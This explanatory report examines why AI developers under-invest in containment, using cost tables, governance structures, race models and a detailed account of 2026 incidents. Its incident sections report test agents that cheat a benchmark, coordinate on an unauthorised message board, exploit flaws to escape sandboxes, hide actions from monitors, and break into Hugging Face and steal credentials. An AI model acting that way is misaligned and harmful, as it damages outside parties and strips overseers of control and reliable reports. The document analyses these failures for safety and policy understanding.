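# Why AI companies do or do not build in containment: incentives, corporate governance, outside checks and competition

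## Containment and why a company may build too little of it

Containment means keeping an AI system within the access and actions its developer has authorised. A system breaches containment when it goes beyond those limits, even if no one is harmed, for example by reading files without permission or reaching the internet from a machine that should have no connection. A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure that helps contain the system, such as isolating the machine, limiting what the system can log in to, monitoring what it does or keeping a way to stop it.

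Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, largely decide for themselves how much containment to build. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Anthropic, which develops Claude, told prospective shareholders in 2026 that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (an S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public). Spending on containment is therefore a business decision, and a company can rationally spend too little because much of the spending protects other people.

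### The stages of a model's life

Developers train a model by having it attempt tasks, including increasingly long ones in which it writes and runs code. The basic safeguard is a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from outside systems except where the task needs access. Developers also log what the model does and keep a way to halt the run.

In practice, testing overlaps with training. Evaluators want to know the worst a model can do, so they may switch off the filters that would otherwise make it refuse, leaving the sandbox to provide most of the protection. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a catastrophic accident in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did break into another company's systems.

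Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model in its own work, often before any public release. A sandbox helps less here because the model is meant to work on the company's real code and data. The company relies instead on narrow permissions, human approval of consequential actions, and software that monitors the model's activity and can cut off its access.

When a developer releases a model, it can screen requests and answers with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content), check who its customers are, and widen access in steps. It can also withdraw the model later, unless it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Anthropic warned investors that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring, and that someone may disable them by accident.

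### Designing safeguards in, or adding them after a failure

A developer can plan for containment from the start, for example by building its training system to give each task only the connections it needs. Or it can build for speed and add missing safeguards after something goes wrong. Waiting often looks like less work at the time of the decision, but it usually takes more work in total, because engineers will have written other software that relies on the open access.

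Suppose that a safeguard costs $50 million to include in the original design and $150 million to add after a failure. If the chance of a failure is 10%, waiting has an expected cost of $15 million, compared with $50 million for building the safeguard in. The $50 million also comes out of this year's budget, while the $150 million would come out of a later one that someone else may be responsible for. And a failure shows which safeguard was missing, whereas a designer has to guess in advance. This calculation leaves out the damage from the failure itself, but a company can ignore most of that damage when it falls on others.

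A middle course is to add safeguards late, but before anyone gets hurt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when tests before release could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach depends on the tests detecting the problem. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected until after release.

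### Who pays for the safeguards and who bears the accident

The safety tax is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up by adding safeguards. The developer bears nearly all of this loss, but the harm from an accident is shared more widely. The part that falls on outsiders is an externality, meaning harm that a decision causes to people other than the one who makes it.

Economists who study accidents call a level of care efficient when one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one more dollar of expected harm to anyone. Trout explains that in an idealised world, a company that is legally liable for the harm it causes and judges the odds correctly chooses that level on its own. He lists reasons why real companies take less care: they may own too little to pay for a large disaster, count on a government rescue, or have founders who are optimists.

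The main developers differ in who owns and controls them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit took 26% and Microsoft kept a stake, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic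 IPO*. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Meta is also listed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. xAI, which develops Grok, is part of SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Elon Musk's hands. SpaceX listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In China, DeepSeek came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, while Alibaba and Xiaomi are listed companies.

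Executives and owners may want different amounts of containment. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how far it would accept real sacrifices for safety.

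Executives can also have more reason than some shareholders to put speed ahead of containment. An executive whose standing depends on the next release gains from speed, while a pension fund with shares across the whole economy would lose money on its other holdings if there were a serious accident. The public bears most of the harm from an accident but also has an interest in getting useful models soon.

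### A worked example

Take a company that can choose among three levels of safeguards before it trains a new model. The numbers are invented. With no safeguards there is a 10% chance of an accident. Basic safeguards cost $50 million and leave a 4% chance, and full safeguards cost $200 million and leave 1%. An accident would cost the company $1 billion in repairs, claims and lost business. It would cost society as a whole $10 billion, a figure that includes the company's own loss. For each level the expected total is

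price of safeguards + (chance of accident × loss).

| Safeguards | Price | Chance of accident | Expected total for the company | Expected total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100M | $1,000M |
| Basic | $50M | 4% | **$90M** | $450M |
| Full | $200M | 1% | $210M | **$300M** |

The company is neither reckless nor misinformed, yet it picks basic safeguards where someone who counted everybody's losses would pick full ones. Stopping at basic safeguards saves the company $120 million in expectation but adds $270 million to other people's expected losses, leaving society $150 million worse off.

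Moving from basic to full safeguards costs another $150 million and removes three percentage points of risk, which is worth the money to anyone who stands to lose at least $5 billion ($150 million divided by 0.03). The company stands to lose only a fifth of that, $1 billion. Moving from no safeguards to basic ones is worth the money to anyone who stands to lose more than about $830 million. The company is only slightly above that threshold, and if its own loss were $800 million, it would build no safeguards.

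Larger disasters widen the gap. If the accident cost society $100 billion, the figures in the last column would be $10 billion, $4.05 billion and $1.2 billion, while the company's column would not change as long as its own loss stayed at $1 billion.

The safeguards discussed so far cost only money, but safeguards often take time as well, and time is worth a lot of money to these companies. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, or roughly $4.2 billion a month. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts revenue for the first half at $16.29 billion, so the third quarter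 brought in about $5.6 billion a month.

A company that holds back a new model for a month loses only part of its monthly sales, because its older models keep selling. Suppose the new model would have added a tenth, or $420 million, to OpenAI's monthly sales, and that only full safeguards delay its release. (Lost revenue overstates lost profit, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic told investors that many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use.) The company's expected total cost for full safeguards then rises from $210 million to $630 million, against $90 million for basic ones. The delay costs more than twice as much as the safeguards themselves. The company would now prefer full safeguards only if it stood to lose $19 billion in an accident. That is nearly double the accident's total cost to society, so even a company that had to pay for all the harm would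 choose basic safeguards.

A short delay could also lead the company to drop basic safeguards. They leave it only $10 million better off than having none, which is less than two hours of revenue at OpenAI's rate. If adding them delays the release and the delay costs more than that, "none" becomes the cheapest option. A rival that releases in the meantime may also keep the customers it wins.

Whether the delay should change society's choice is harder to settle. Customers keep the money they don't spend on the late model or spend it with another developer, so most of the $420 million is not a loss to society. But they do lose the benefit the model would have given them during that month. Full safeguards remain the best choice for society if that benefit is worth less than $150 million, and basic safeguards are best if it is worth more. People who agree on every risk in the table can still disagree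 about this choice because they expect different benefits from the model.

### Safeguards that pay for themselves

Many safeguards also benefit the company that builds them, which the example leaves out. Anthropic told investors that hackers or its own insiders might steal data about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Narrow permissions and close monitoring hinder a thief as much as they hinder a misbehaving model, so a company with trade secrets would want them anyway. A sandbox that keeps a faulty training job away from shared machines also keeps the company's service running.

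The risk of losing customers is another reason to take care. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures of AI agents to lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or damage to the trust of business clients. Lost trust could be expensive for Anthropic. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reported, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them for nine months would cost more revenue than the whole accident costs the company in the example. Full safeguards need only be worth $120 million more to the company than basic ones, in thefts prevented and customers kept, to become its cheapest option in the table, leaving delay aside. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each bring in at least $10 million a year, so a dozen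 of them would supply that much revenue.

This is a good reason to expect some containment without any outside pressure. How much depends on who would get hurt. Trout separates accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm third parties, and finds from a survey of the economics literature that markets discipline the first kind much better. Buyers who fear a faulty product pay less for it or go elsewhere. The owner of a server that a model breaks into during a test may never have bought anything from the developer and so has no custom to withdraw. Even with customers, Trout notes, care tends to fall further short the less they can see of a product's safety, and a client can see almost nothing of how a developer isolates its training runs. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in gaps that insurance might fill, but the distinction itself is a standard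 one.)

An accident at one AI company can also hurt the reputations of the others. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore has a reason to care about the others' containment. But rivals would also bear part of the damage from a company's own accident, and the company has little reason to spend money sparing them.

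Four broad approaches can bring the company's choice closer to the public's, and they act on different parts of the calculation. The first is to give the choice, or a veto over it, to people who count the full $10 billion. The second is a promise that commits the company to full safeguards before it knows what the delay will cost. The third is outside checks on the company's risk estimates. A developer that puts its risk without safeguards at 2% rather than 10% will see no reason to build any, and somebody else may have to correct the estimate. The fourth is to change who pays, by raising the company's own share from $1 billion towards the $5 billion at which full safeguards become worth their price, although no company can pay out more than it has.

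## The 2026 containment failures and the decisions behind them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running code and using other software.) OpenAI's staff had noticed agents breaking the rules as early as May and had several chances to step in before the agents reached another company.

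Most of the record comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, after three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or its own investigation, and nearly all the agent transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. There is little evidence about earlier decisions besides OpenAI's own account.

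### Warnings from May to July

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no direct access to the internet. But agents in different sandboxes could install software from the same server. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note on that server asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found notes on the server and added their own, and it became a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. By May 26 agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

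An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI. Agents kept misusing the server in June.

On June 27 a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also saw that agents taking the test were using a server as a message board and to reach other machines. The staff on call nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report.

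The activity continued for another week, until it crashed the server late on July 4. Responders discovered only then that agents had held administrator rights over the server since June 26. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and built a replacement.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, two days after that discovery. It explains that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But a team at the company had seen messages in May, and responders had recognised the board on June 27. Rebuilding the server wiped the old board as a side effect, but by the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new one.

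### The attack and its discovery

The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they expected the grading program to check how they had obtained the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the extra effort was pointless under either explanation.

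About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and METR estimates that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected credentials for the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

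By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. On July 19 a security alert about this activity led staff to investigate. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. The next day OpenAI found that credentials its agents had collected matched some that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. It informed Hugging Face and made its role public on July 21.

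### Monitoring that did not cover the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests from customers. Measuring a model's full abilities is a good reason to remove a safeguard that blocks its actions. But a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and alerts staff to anything suspicious, can run during a test without changing what the test measures, so the same reason doesn't justify leaving it out.

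OpenAI already ran these monitors on many of its large training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, which it considered the riskiest activities, but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check this claim, and an earlier version of the system might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the run, which the staff on call did not do on June 27.

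OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, the missing safeguard, takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. That is a large overhead across a whole research programme but a modest one for a single test.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. After one of the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, the run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it.

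### Breaches elsewhere

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers, was involved in some of the year's incidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but that the company says they were separate from the Hugging Face attack. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

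The number of companies that had breaches is weaker evidence that containment is too hard for anyone if those companies shared a contractor. Several breaches that trace back to one contractor's test environment are closer to one failure than to several. A developer could also keep its own sandboxes in good order and still suffer a breach through the contractor's.

Some of those affected heard about incidents late, including the Australian government, whose files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, were involved. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So the incidents that were public by summer were only part of the total, and a company that searches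 its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't.

### What the companies gave up

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let work resume case by case. It also shut down the research model behind most of the attack, along with related models. Staff reported on July 23 that no models from that family were still running, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

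On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and had not started by August 26.

Some of these delays had causes other than Hugging Face. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. It began releasing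 GPT-6 Astra in early September, weeks after the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence of another incident, involving a different group of OpenAI's agents, emerged around the same time.

OpenAI began a second pause on September 20, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. A monitor caught it, according to the company's account in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI resumed the work on October 1.

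If a new model brings in $420 million a month in extra sales, as assumed earlier, delaying its release by 11 days would cost around $150 million. The pause probably cost less, because stopping training for 11 days doesn't necessarily delay a release by 11 days.

Before the restart, OpenAI disconnected the environments where it trains frontier models from the live internet. It has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that blocks the models if the system itself fails. These restrictions are looser in internal deployment, where OpenAI's staff can still give a model access to the wider internet and the company's code and Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

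OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. If customers see the newer model as a replacement, they waited two to seven weeks longer than planned.

Anthropic halted some evaluations and paused some of its training environments. Exame reports that the halt was temporary and covered some of the testing in which models had internet access. On November 30, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a longer delay, putting off pre-training of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training.

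Amodei said that no safety incident had caused this delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He wanted stronger safeguards before training began, and said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. If his account is right, this is the clearest case of a developer delaying training to strengthen containment before a failure. OpenAI's two training pauses came after failures, though its limits on Astra were also a response to test results.

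### Was it commercial haste?

OpenAI had a strong financial incentive to move quickly, and parts of the record are consistent with it putting speed first. It restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. It also left out a form of monitoring that uses valuable computing power, and it released a more capable model within weeks of the attack.

But the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and ExploitGym brought in no revenue. OpenAI would have lost far less by stopping the test for a few days in June than it gave up in August and September. Even a company that cared only about its own losses would have stopped the test if it had understood the risk. So it is unlikely that anyone deliberately risked an attack to save time.

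Haste could have contributed to the failures less directly. Staff who are used to moving fast may be reluctant to interrupt an experiment, and a team preparing a release may never get round to extending a monitor to another set of tests. The decision to restart on July 7 fits this explanation best, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken control of one of its servers.

The later pauses are weak evidence of how seriously a company had taken containment. A company would slow down after such an attack whether it had always taken containment seriously or had neglected it and now faced public anger.

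### Was it weak oversight?

The dates strongly support this explanation. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the people who decided how to respond in July did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident. It has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company has some reason to favour this explanation, because new procedures are easier to announce than a change in commercial priorities, but its own timeline does show that warnings were missed.

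Oversight at the top of the company would not necessarily have helped. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require OpenAI to halt a release, but OpenAI was not planning to release the research model that drove the attack. The important decisions were about whether to keep a test running, and in June the on-call staff gave the advice.

Weak oversight can also be a result of haste. Companies decide how many people watch the alerts and how much computing power goes to monitoring, and they could use those resources to build the next model instead.

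### Was containment simply too hard?

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the attack, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. When staff blocked one route, agents found others within days. Even after the security overhaul, agents that OpenAI had told to try to break out of its research environments escaped sandboxes and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

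Monitors can also fail. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI could not have eliminated every unknown flaw in its software, however much it spent or however good its intentions were.

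Technical difficulty is a good explanation for why the agents got out, but not for why OpenAI took so long to stop them. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the first move to shut the test down. OpenAI chose to let the June run continue and to leave the tests unmonitored. Cutting training off from the live internet was also possible, since OpenAI had done it by October, though it says its security work after the attack came at great cost and delayed research.

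OpenAI still faced competition at the time of the September incident, and one of its models again found a way onto the internet. But this time a monitor was running, and OpenAI halted its most capable models. The known result was contact with a chatbot instead of a break-in at another company. This suggests that better oversight can limit the damage even when the sandbox fails. However, this is only one comparison, the models and flaws were different, and by September OpenAI's leaders had a recent and very public reason to care about containment.

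On this evidence, the agents escaped because containing them was technically difficult, and most of the time they had afterwards was due to weak oversight. Haste may have caused the weak oversight, but the record does not establish that.

### Facts that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful fact to learn would be why the staff on call advised against stopping the test on June 27. They may have thought the activity was harmless, which would point to poor training or missing information. They may have lacked the authority to stop a run, which would be a failure of oversight. Or they may have worried about delaying someone's work, which would mean that haste contributed directly. It would also help to know the reason for the restart on July 7. A deadline for the test results would support the commercial explanation, particularly if anyone had asked for more time to investigate.

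Another question is whether anyone at OpenAI proposed monitoring these evaluations before July. If managers rejected the idea because of its cost, incentives mattered a great deal. If nobody raised it, the failure was one of oversight. If engineers tried but could not make the monitors work reliably, the technical explanation would be more plausible.

Future incidents will also provide evidence. If agents keep escaping about as often as before but staff now stop them within minutes, then most of the harm in July was avoidable. If agents also learn to get past the monitors, technical difficulty will explain more of the failures, and the remaining choice may be whether to train such models at all.

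Outside investigators may not be able to find out people's reasons. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such investigations would show how the models came to act as they did, but not why staff let the test continue.

In November, OpenAI let four outside organisations examine its safeguards in training and internal use. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The reasons for the June and July decisions are the sort of thing employees would know but technical records might not show. A court case, such as California's lawsuit, may be more likely to bring out the internal messages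 from those weeks.

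## When competition weakens safeguards and when it does not

Competition might explain why a company that understands a risk still moves too fast. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Felstead (2025) quotes this passage in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and argues that commercial pressure could lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safeguards because the others might cut theirs.

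The argument that competition weakens safeguards rests on four premises. A company that finishes ahead of its rivals gains money or influence that they cannot fully win back. Safeguards take time. A company can't see how careful its rivals are being, so it has to allow that they may be rushing. And a serious accident hurts every company, including the careful ones, so a company's own care gives it little protection.

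### A two-company example

Suppose two companies are developing similar models and each must choose whether to be careful or fast. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 60 | 10 |

Being fast brings in 60 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 10 instead of 0 if the rival is fast. Each company therefore does better by being fast whatever its rival does, so two companies that reason this way get 10 each, when they would get 50 each if both were careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if they all cooperated, but each company believes it is better off not cooperating.

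In both columns, however, being fast is worth only 10 more than being careful, so adding an expected cost of more than 10 to being fast reverses the result. If the cost is 12, a fast company gets 48 against a careful rival, when being careful would get it 50, and −2 against a fast rival, when being careful would get it 0. The cost could be a fine, lost customers or damage to the company's own systems. But because it is an expected cost, a rare accident has to be very expensive to change the decision. If rushing adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident, the accident must cost the company more than 200, four times what it earns when both companies are careful.

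Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make cooperation likelier. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

- Companies gain more when everyone is careful (a higher 50).
- A careful company loses less if its rival rushes (a higher 0).
- A company gains less by rushing while its rival is careful (a lower 60).
- Companies lose more when everyone rushes (a lower 10).

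The other condition is trust that the rival will be careful. Trust makes no difference with the payoffs in the table, because going fast has a higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to be careful. But if the payoff for rushing past a careful rival were 45 instead of 60, a company would choose to be careful as long as it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

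Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they describe as a kind of worst case and don't find plausible. They also assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

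A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case where nobody knows how skilled anybody is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

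s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

The model has two other versions. In one, teams know only their own skill, and the less skilled ones take more risk to make up for it. In the other, everyone knows everyone's skill, so the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, and a bigger lead lets it be safer. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

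| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, less hostility between teams always makes the outcome safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of skill set at μ = 4 and hostility at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

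Surprisingly, teams are safest when none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team has a reason to cut its precautions if it learns that it is behind, or that it is ahead but a rival is close.

The model leaves out a great deal. In it, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. The race has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Any added safety slows a team down, no customer or court punishes carelessness, and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The model is best read as showing what follows if the premises of the race argument hold.

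### What being first is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify the race. The paper models three companies competing as AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Getting there sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

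In this model, most of the risk of catastrophe comes from the contest for the prize. When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize went to a company at random, with no bonus for speed, the period would last 55 months and the chance would be 12%, even though each company would still ignore the risk it imposed on the others. A common rule set to maximise their combined profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%.

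These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the pressure to race the model attributes to the contest. If the contest were half as decisive, the model's chance of catastrophe would be 49%. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the first-mover advantage, which the model cannot estimate.

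The advantage of being first may not be large. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research, know more about what customers want and face clearer regulation. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. AI companies may also have to win their lead again with every model.

The market for AI models so far fits this more sceptical view. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public product, but on the figures given earlier, Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than OpenAI's at the end of November. The companies may count revenue differently, but OpenAI's early lead did not keep Anthropic out of the market. This is weaker evidence about the future, because a small lead could grow quickly if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Executives who expect that will race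 even if being first has not mattered much so far.

### The time that safeguards take

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team can become safer only by becoming slower. Real safeguards vary in how much they slow a developer. Testing a finished model delays its release unless the developer can run the tests while other work continues. Monitoring mostly uses computing power.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much monitoring would set a company back in a race. Because computing power keeps growing and research has diminishing returns, halving the share that a company devotes to capability research lengthens the 18-month period only to 22.1 months. If monitoring increased the computing power needed for that research by 20%, in line with OpenAI's estimate, the period would be about 19 months. If only one of three rival companies monitored, its chance of winning the prize would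 fall from 33.3% to 31.6%.

A drop of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of winning looks small, but its cost depends on the size of the prize. If winning is worth $100 billion, the expected loss is $1.7 billion, more than the full cost of the $1 billion accident in the earlier worked example. A company that expects to win a prize that large could leave out even a cheap safeguard.

The race also depends on how hard it is to make more capable AI safe. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a company's chance of winning, while safety raises the chance of avoiding a disaster. As performance increases, however, the same spending on safety achieves less. The size of this effect, θ, represents the safety tax.

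In the model, making computing power more expensive makes AI safer if θ, which measures how strongly better performance makes safety harder, is greater than α/β. Here α measures how well safety improves with more computing power, and β does the same for performance. Suppose that both improve with the square root of computing power, so that α/β is 1. If θ is 2, a company that doubles its safety and performance budgets lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, because the gain in performance makes safety harder faster than the extra safety spending can make up for it. Cheaper computing power is then dangerous. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%, so cheaper computing power helps.

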